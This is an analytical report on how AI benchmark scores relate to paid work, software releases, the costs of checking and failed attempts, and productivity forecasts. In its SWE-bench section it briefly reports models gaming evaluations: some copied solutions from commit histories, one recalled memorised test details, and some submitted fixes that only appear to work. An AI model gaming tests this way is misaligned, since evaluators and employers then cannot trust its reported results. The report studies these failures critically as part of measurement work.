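The type of output probably explains much of the gap between models' results on the Index and on GDPval. Models handle text much better than sound, video or 3D geometry. One GDPval task is to prepare a quotation for a medical equipment company from a spreadsheet of prices, while one Index project is to build a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and animate five of their features.

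Mazeika and colleagues sharpened the contrast by leaving out content writing and related categories, partly because AI systems could already do many of those projects. This was sensible for a benchmark meant to track future progress, but it lowered the starting score. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Suppose that a quarter of a company's freelance projects are like GDPval's tasks and the rest are like the Index's. With the scores from February, the best models could do about 21% of the projects to a professional standard (0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 4%). If the proportions were reversed, the same models could do about 57%.

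The context supplied with a task matters too. GDPval gives the agent exactly what it needs, while APEX-Agents gives it a deliberately messy file system, with duplicates and unfinished work for unrelated clients, so the agent must first find the relevant documents. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the conflict between GDPval and the Index to the content and context of the tasks.

Brand and Burnham suggest that the Index's scores are low partly because its projects are longer. Data that the Center for AI Safety published five months later make this less likely, since success rates were about the same for short and long projects. Task length also doesn't explain how the three benchmarks rank by score, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and the middle score.

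Differences in grading are harder to assess. GDPval's 74% combines the 60% of cases where experts preferred the AI's work with the 14% they called a tie. The Index also counts a tie as a success, so the two stated standards are similar, but Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how either group of judges takes on the perspective of a paying customer. APEX-Agents relies on an AI judge, though checking a text answer against a list of facts is easier than judging an animation. OpenAI has found that its automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

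The benchmarks differ in all these ways, so nobody can tell how much each difference affects the scores. All three scores may also understate what the models of the time could do. For example, APEX-Agents gave its agents 79 tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming libraries that the models could probably have used more effectively than the tools.

The order of the benchmarks may have changed since February, as the best score on the Index is now 41.3%, higher than the best APEX-Agents score was then. OpenAI has moved to a longer internal version of GDPval built from consulting, finance and design projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra, but gives no absolute score. Because the tasks are different, this gain can't be added to the 74% from the old version.

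### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

There is a good case that these benchmarks measure something useful. Clients paid for most of the projects in the Index, and an agent that can do more of them is worth more to people who buy such work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness. But even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could take over the jobs. The two expect progress to show up as better help with separate tasks, while people spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

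Their reason is that each task is a single exchange, in which the agent gets one complete set of instructions and delivers one set of files. It never has to find out what the client really wants, respond to feedback or follow a company policy that the brief doesn't mention. The Index excludes projects that inherently need teamwork or contact with a client. This objection is weaker for freelance work than for office work, because freelancers often start from a written brief with little background. It is strongest when the automation rate is applied to salaried employees.

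The research organisation Epoch AI has tested the objection on its own work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as Epoch AI's staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

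Those two results are consistent because a rubric gives partial credit. A report that meets 65% of its requirements may save a colleague some hours, but nobody would publish it. The Index gives no credit for work that is 65% finished, so it can miss help that is worth paying for. Epoch AI's tests cover work at only one research organisation, so they can't establish how systems perform elsewhere. Still, Fable 5.2 leads the Index by a wide margin and fell short in those tests, which is some evidence that success on self-contained projects doesn't carry over directly to a job.

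The judges had a professional's version of the same project to compare against, and they took 11.4 minutes on average in the first round. A client who receives an agent's floor plan has no such reference and doesn't know whether it belongs to the 41% or the 59%. The cost of an accepted project includes the work of finding out.

The largest uncertainty in a forecast about all remote work is how much agents can do of the work that the Index leaves out. The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Suppose that projects like those in the Index make up half of a company's freelance work, and that agents can do 41% of them acceptably. Agents could then do between 21% and 71% of all the company's freelance work, depending on whether they can do none or all of the other half. Including writing would raise the figure, while including tutoring would lower it. Measuring the Index more precisely would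 not narrow this range, so a forecaster would need to measure how much of the other half agents can do.

The demand for freelance work is also changing, while the Index's 240 projects stay the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. If clients increasingly use AI to do the simple projects themselves and hire freelancers for the rest, agents' pass rate on the Index could rise faster than the share of newly posted projects they can complete.

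## Software: from passing tests to products people use

A project in the Remote Labor Index gets a single verdict, but AI-written code goes through several stages before anyone uses it, most of which leave a dated record. Developers save small changes as commits, then bundle the commits into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project's main code. Someone then merges or rejects the request. Occasionally, the developers package the project as a release that other people can install. So far, AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

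### What maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who run such projects, would merge the changes that pass.

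Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and 47 human ones without knowing which were which. The AI contributions came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the tests. The human contributions were the original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Some of the rejections were a matter of taste, and the maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally run. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. This is fair if maintainers reject good AI work about as often as good human work. The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score in this example anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's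 published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

After the correction, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. METR reported the gaps, and the levels follow from the 265 contributions that passed out of 475 attempts:

| Average of five models on 95 issues | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% |
| Accepted by maintainers, uncorrected | 21% |
| Accepted by maintainers, corrected | 32% |

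The stage pass rate from automatic tests to acceptance was therefore about 57%, or 37% without the correction.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. With the next model, Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working code of poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. The reason for a rejection matters to an employer because a reviewer can tidy clumsy code in minutes, while a fix that only appears to work may reach customers.

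The gap between test scores and acceptance seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, that could easily be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed on one of the three projects. These data cover only five models, so they are weak evidence that the gap will keep widening.

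Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 57% is a starting point for a forecast rather than a current estimate.

### Tests that reject correct work

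Automatic tests can also reject valid work. METR checked for this by showing maintainers the 31 contributions that had failed, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found a much larger problem. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without it fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out, as in one task that described a single fault but had tests for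 three.

The two results can both be right because their denominators differ. METR's 3.7% is a share of issues on which an attempt had failed, while OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of problems that a strong model kept failing. Faulty tests are bound to be common among those problems, because a model that is good at fixing bugs has few other reasons to keep failing. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

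The maintainers in METR's study also wanted more than working code. They accepted only 37% of the AI contributions that had passed the tests, and one of the 27 that had failed. If they were equally strict with both groups, that would suggest about 10% of the failed contributions actually worked. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the acceptance rate among failed contributions runs from about 1% to 18%.

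Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and models have seen some of them in training, an advantage they don't have with a firm's private code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software introduced it.

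OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If these counts of broken tasks are right, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the whole set.

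Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about an unstated requirement. Others are incomplete fixes that passed weak tests. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

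Each kind of error calls for a different correction to the usable share:

| Source of error | Test score is | Correction to the usable share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept work that maintainers would reject | too high | down |
| Tests demand details or features not in the description | too low | up |
| Tests are too weak to catch incomplete fixes | too high | down |
| The model saw or copied the solution | too high | down |

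Correcting for faulty tests can raise the estimate of usable work only by adding work that failed those tests. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%, so the correction could add at most 19 points. If all of the failed work were really working code, and maintainers accepted 57% of it, as they did of the work that passed, the acceptable share would be 57% of the whole benchmark, still well below the score. The score would understate usable work only if maintainers accepted newer models' code much more often, and METR's study is too old to show whether they do.

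### From code written to software released

METR paid its maintainers to review every contribution, but many ordinary projects skip this step. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. A project's high merge rate may therefore reflect only a lack of review.

Much agent-written code never reaches a pull request. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-produced code survived into commits. Some of the rest was probably exploratory, but a count of generated lines still overstates output.

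In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, by combining GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used which AI tool. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

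Developers who adopt a tool may differ from those who don't, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. A comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how much each person's activity had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
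|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +31% |

The paper rounds the sums for commits, projects and releases to 180%, 50% and 30%. People may tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

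The drop from 180% to 30% is real, but no group of developers went through the whole sequence. The last column adds up effects from separate groups, some of which adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. The 180% also includes commits by autonomous agents, while the 30% includes nothing for them because the study couldn't isolate their effect on releases. Without autonomous agents, the drop is from 145% to 31%, which is somewhat smaller but still large.

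The 180% is also an average of individual percentages. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although total commits rise by only 11%. The effects were largest for developers who had done little before. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%. A forecaster estimating how much more code a team of full-time professionals will write should start nearer to 90% than to 180%.

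Results also varied between tools. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. For GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, the effects on releases were about 1% and 0%, with standard errors of 8 and 4 points, respectively. These figures come only from developers who already published releases, a much smaller group than the full sample.

Demirer and colleagues used app store data to study the final stage, whether anyone uses the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the three platforms.

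These data are separate from the developer study, and nobody tracked the same developers from commits to downloads. The 180% increase in code, the 30% increase in releases and the lack of any increase in use therefore can't be read as successive pass rates for the same work. App store data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the value.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps have not served users better by filling small niches, partly because a growing share of them find almost no audience. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubles over the same period, the number that reach ten ratings rises by a third, from 21 to 28 for every 100 new apps at the start. More apps may therefore be finding a small audience even while total use stays flat.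 Total use may be flat because the additional apps are poor or because users have not found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One faster step among several

A hypothetical example shows why gains shrink on the way to release. A team spends ten hours on each change to its software: four to write it, three to review and revise it, two to test it and one to release it. With 400 working hours a month, the team finishes 40 changes.

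| What gets faster | Hours per change | Changes per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | |
| Writing takes 1 hour instead of 4 | 7 | 57 | 43% |
| Writing takes no time | 6 | 67 | 67% |
| Writing and review take 1 hour each | 5 | 80 | 100% |

Writing code four times as fast raises output by 43%, and even eliminating writing time entirely would raise it by only 67%. Both figures hold only if the people who write the code can spend the time they save on review and testing. If only a few senior staff are qualified to review, and they can handle 44 changes a month, output rises by 10% and the other changes wait for review.

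Demirer and colleagues fit a more general version of this to their data. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. If the input to a stage grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily more input can replace human effort. A σ below 1 means neither the input nor human effort is much use without the other. Their best estimates are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

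Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times, once for each stage from files to releases, gives 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%. With an unlimited supply of code, the same calculation gives 9.5%, so by this estimate autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the increase in releases possible from a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they chose the two values to match the autocomplete results, so the close fit is not an independent test. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete, which makes sense if they also help with the later stages.

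### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

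Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimated increase ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

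The data show little sign that the public target led people to game it, for instance by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues still warn that none of this measures what the added code achieves, and they report no figures for releases, customers or profit.

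Review took the strain. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than others by the same author in the same month.

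Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not clearly different from zero. This difference may help explain why AI slowed developers down in a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which Bhati summarises. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them faster, but took 19% longer when they could use it.

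The tools used in that trial are now out of date. METR ran a follow-up with later ones and in February 2026 reported signs of a speedup, but it considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The earlier result is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time they save.

### Automating review and release

AI may be able to take over the slow steps too. In the hypothetical team, cutting review to one hour would change the increase from 43% to 100%. If a bottleneck is only a step that nobody has automated yet, a forecast based on today's losses will be too low.

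There is decent evidence for this in code review. At He and colleagues' company, AI review overtook human review within months, and visible signs of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Bhati reports that Google has deployed an AI reviewer to tens of thousands of developers, along with a system that proposes edits in response to reviewers' comments. These tools could save time, since an average change at Google takes its author about an hour of active work between sending it for review and submitting it.

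Demirer and colleagues' results support this. Autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, the reverse of the usual pattern, because they prepare the whole pull request. Each generation of tools has entered the development process at a later stage than the last, so the researchers expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

It is much less certain that automated review is as good as human review. The measures available to He and colleagues don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, all of which can take longer to appear than the study lasted. A merge rate is also a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. And if similar models write and review the code, they may overlook the same faults, as may have happened with the automated judge of freelance projects. Independent checks help. GitHub,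 for example, now scans agents' code for known vulnerabilities and leaked passwords before a pull request is final, and says this has stopped hundreds of potential problems.

For release, the reply is still mostly a prediction, because neither study measured agents that publish software on their own. The decision to release also often depends on things outside the code, such as whether customers are ready for a change. A forecaster can allow for automation by giving each stage its own rate of improvement, but should raise the estimate for review only when the numbers of merges, outages and security flaws all stay steady while people review less.

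## What a correct result costs

To get a correct result, an employer pays to run the model, and also pays for failed attempts, for people to check the work, and for errors that the checks miss. In many jobs, these last three together cost more than running the model, so a fall in AI prices can leave the economically usable share of the system's capability almost unchanged.

### Failed attempts

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give a simple formula for the cost of failures:

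cost per correct result = c / p

Suppose an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a correct result costs an average of c/p. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds four times in five therefore costs $12.50 per correct result.

Choosing the model with the lowest fee per attempt can raise the cost of a correct result. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $20 per correct result, while one that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $10. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the cheapest model per attempt is the most expensive per successful task.

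Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025, and assumed that a human expert would solve any problem the expert could solve more cheaply than the model. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer from the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as one from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from a hard mathematics contest, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with o1, presumably because the expert had to solve most of the problems when the small model was used.

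Raising accuracy can raise the cost per correct result. Taking the majority answer of three runs can increase a success rate from 80% to 90%, but it triples the spending, so the cost in the first example would rise from $12.50 to about $33. Majority voting didn't lower the cost on any of the six sets of problems that Erol and colleagues tried. It may still be worth paying for where errors are expensive, because the formula doesn't include the cost of errors.

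The formula also assumes that a failed task can succeed on a retry. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task costs $12.50 per correct result. But if an agent always succeeds on the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails on the other 20, retries will never complete those 20. If people do them for $100 each, the average cost per correct result is $28 when the firm knows in advance which tasks to give them, and $30 when it pays for one failed attempt at each to find out. A forecaster should therefore calculate the cost for each type of task before averaging.

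### When delegation pays

Somebody usually has to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Let v be the cost of checking one result and h the cost of having a person do the task. If the checks are perfect and a person redoes every failure, delegating a task costs on average:

c + v + (1 − p) × h

Delegation pays when this is less than h, which simplifies to:

c + v < p × h

Suppose that h is $100, c is $10 and v is $20. The agent and the check cost $30 together, so the success rate has to be above 30% for delegation to save money. If checking were free, it would only have to be above 10%. At a success rate of 80%, delegation costs an average of $50 per task and saves $50.

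The firm could also send failures back to the agent. If each new attempt is independent, a correct result costs (c + v) / p, or $37.50 at a success rate of 80%. The break-even point is still 30%.

Real checks miss some errors. Let m be the share of errors that the check misses and L the loss from each one. The average cost of delegating becomes:

c + v + (1 − p) × ((1 − m) × h + m × L)

If the check misses a tenth of errors and each miss costs $2,000, the required success rate follows in four steps:

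1. The average failure costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $290.
2. The agent and the check cost $30, which leaves $70 of the $100 to cover failures.
3. The failure rate must therefore be below 70/290, or about 24%.
4. The success rate must be above about 76%.

The required rate depends heavily on both m and L:

| Loss from each missed error | Check misses 10% of errors | Check misses 30% of errors |
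|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 68% |
| $2,000 | 76% | 90% |
| $10,000 | 94% | 98% |

A better check can help as much as a better model. With a loss of $2,000, a check that misses only 5% of errors lowers the required success rate from 76% to 64%, or to 69% if that check costs $30 instead of $20. Skipping the check saves $20 per task but lets every error through, so in this example it is cheaper only when the agent succeeds more than 98.8% of the time.

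The example favors human work by assuming that people make no errors. If a person makes an undetected $2,000 error on 2% of tasks, human work costs an average of $140 per task, and the required success rate falls from 76% to 66%. Failed attempts can also be useful. If checks are perfect and a person can repair a typical failure for $70 instead of redoing the task for $100, delegation saves money at any success rate above zero.

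### The price of an accepted freelance project

The Remote Labor Index provides enough data for a rough estimate of real costs. Dividing the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 spending cap for each model by that model's automation rate gives the most that an accepted project could have cost, excluding the cost of checking. The professionals' versions of the 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, an average of about $600 each.

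| Model | Spending cap | Automation rate | Maximum cost per accepted project | Break-even spending per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 | $95 |

The last column is p × h, the most a buyer could spend on each attempt before it would be cheaper to hire freelancers for everything. Any spending on checking the work lowers that limit. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but if both had spent up to their caps, Fable 5 would have cost more per success.

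At Opus 4.8's success rate, a buyer would have to check 12 deliverables to find an acceptable one. At the judges' average of 11.4 minutes each, this would take about 2 hours 20 minutes, compared with about 70 minutes for Fable 5. If the buyer's time costs $40 an hour, checking adds roughly $90 per accepted project for Opus 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5. A real client would probably take longer than the judges did.

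Relying on the Center's automated judge would make the work look much cheaper than it is. For GPT-5.5, the maximum cost per accepted project would appear to be about $280 instead of $800.

The caps overstate what agents spent. The Center chose them so that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects, and it hasn't published average spending. If Fable 5 spent $60 per project on average in July, an accepted project cost about $380, well below the freelancers' price.

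A buyer could also hold back projects that the agent is likely to fail. Suppose the buyer sends only half of the projects, and this half contains 90% of Fable 5's successes. The success rate would rise from 15.8% to 28.5%, and the maximum cost per accepted project would fall to about $530.

The average freelance price may be too high a comparison, though, because the projects that agents complete can be cheaper than average. The projects Manus completed were worth only $287 each. But the average also understates the price in current dollars, because freelancers did most of the projects over the previous five years and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation.

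Mazeika and colleagues use their own measure of savings, autoflation, which is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if the cheapest successful method does each project. It excludes the cost of failed attempts, so it shows what a buyer could save by knowing in advance which methods would succeed. If every project were worth $600 and Fable 5 always spent its full $150, its 38 successes would save $17,100, or 12% of the total. A buyer who lacked that knowledge and tried Fable 5 on all 240 projects would spend $36,000 to avoid $22,800 in freelance fees.

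At the newest score, Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3%, an average of $150 per attempt would mean about $360 per accepted project, and the break-even spending would be almost $250 per attempt. Whether agents are already cheaper than freelancers on these projects therefore depends on how much Fable 5.2's attempts actually cost and how long a client would take to check its work.

### Computer vision and the cost of building a system

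Anyone can rent an agent for a single project, but a system built for one firm has to earn back its development cost. In a 2024 MIT-led study of computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues made the first careful estimate of how much feasible automation would earn back that cost.

The researchers began with tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations that a vision system could in principle do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, including data, computing and engineers' time, and compared it with what a firm pays its staff for the task. At the costs of the time, they estimated that a system would be cheaper than staff for tasks that make up 23% of the pay for vision tasks.

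Scale mattered because much of a system's cost is the same however much work it does. The study's bakery spends $14,000 a year on visual checks. A system that cost $100,000 to build and lasted five years would cost $20,000 a year, so the bakery would lose money on it even if it never made a mistake and cost nothing to run. If ten such bakeries shared the system, each would pay $2,000 a year.

The 23% could therefore rise if systems became cheaper or if a supplier sold one system to many firms. Svanberg and colleagues modelled both changes. They estimated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the vision tasks to be worth automating.

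### From exposed tasks to economic growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% in one of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effect. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, over ten years. The calculation has four steps:

1. Tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of the economy, weighted by pay.
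2. Of these, 23% will be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. Experiments with AI tools in professional writing and customer support suggest an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.
4. If 4.6% of the economy becomes 14.4% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowered the result to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn and that later tasks will be harder. His GDP forecast is somewhat higher because it includes additional investment. Wan and colleagues put it at roughly 0.9% to 1.6% over the decade.

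The usual objection to the second step is that it applies the 23%, which comes from vision systems, to tasks that mostly involve language models. This is the same mistake as multiplying shares measured on different sets of tasks. Each firm would have to build its own vision system, but a general-purpose model spreads its development cost over millions of customers, so the bakery would largely avoid the cost of building its own.

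The error could be in either direction, however. Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems accurate enough to replace the worker, while a person may need to check a language model's output every time. In the $100 example, the check cost twice as much as the agent. A firm also has to connect a rented model to its records and test it. For a task that comes up ten times a year, even a small setup cost can outweigh the savings.

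Timing is a separate problem. The 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, while the forecast covers ten years in which costs were likely to fall. But correcting this factor alone can't produce a large forecast, as the first three rows of this table show:

| Exposed share | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
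| 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 38% | 50% | 14.4% | 2.7% |
| 38% | 50% | 28.8% | 5.5% |

The 38% is the share of tasks with large time savings in Wan and colleagues' simulations. It is not weighted by pay, so the last two rows are only illustrations. Doubling the cost saving is plausible if agents do whole tasks, because the experiments Acemoglu used measured people working with AI assistance.

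Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), keeping Acemoglu's framework but interpreting the evidence for its factors differently. They estimated a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The low end is Acemoglu's result expressed as an annual rate. The median would add about 7% over a decade, ten times his estimate.

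Newer work on vision, such as Li and colleagues' estimate of 11%, doesn't establish which value to use. For language models, estimating the share worth automating would require data on accuracy, checking and setup costs for each type of task.

A more basic objection is that the formula counts only savings on tasks people already do, so it leaves out most of the gain from new products or faster research. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could enable sustained GDP growth of 10% to 20% a year. Changing the 23% to any other value would not bring Acemoglu's forecast anywhere near that. The disagreement is about whether AI will mainly make existing work cheaper or greatly speed up the discovery of new technology, and estimating the usable share of today's tasks can't resolve it.

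### Why price trends disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from a few per cent a year to hundreds of times a year, and some studies find that costs are rising. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different prices:

| What the estimate follows | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model's price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | down 7% |
| Price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | down 40% |
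| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | down 5- to 10-fold |
| Cost of running the best-scoring model | April 2024 to November 2025 | up 3- to 18-fold |

The first two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows each model separately misses most of the improvement. Zhu's adjusted index estimates what a constant level of capability would have cost each month.

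That index is sensitive to how the capability scale is built. Its annual fall ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how measurement error is treated and whether six suspect benchmarks are included. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheaper capable models came out. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the effect of using more tokens. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 12-fold a year on contest mathematics. The estimate was also about 5-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes that is the closest of the three to paid work, but with only 13 data points, its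 90% interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three parts by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can run and which therefore sell at low margins:

| | Science questions | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
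| All three, multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The part of the price decline due to competition can't continue forever, because profit margins can only shrink so far. Without it, prices would fall about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites some older estimates that are far higher, with the raw price of a fixed capability falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of that decline came from developers spending more on training to get smaller models that are cheap to run. Gundlach and colleagues also found faster declines at higher scores. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

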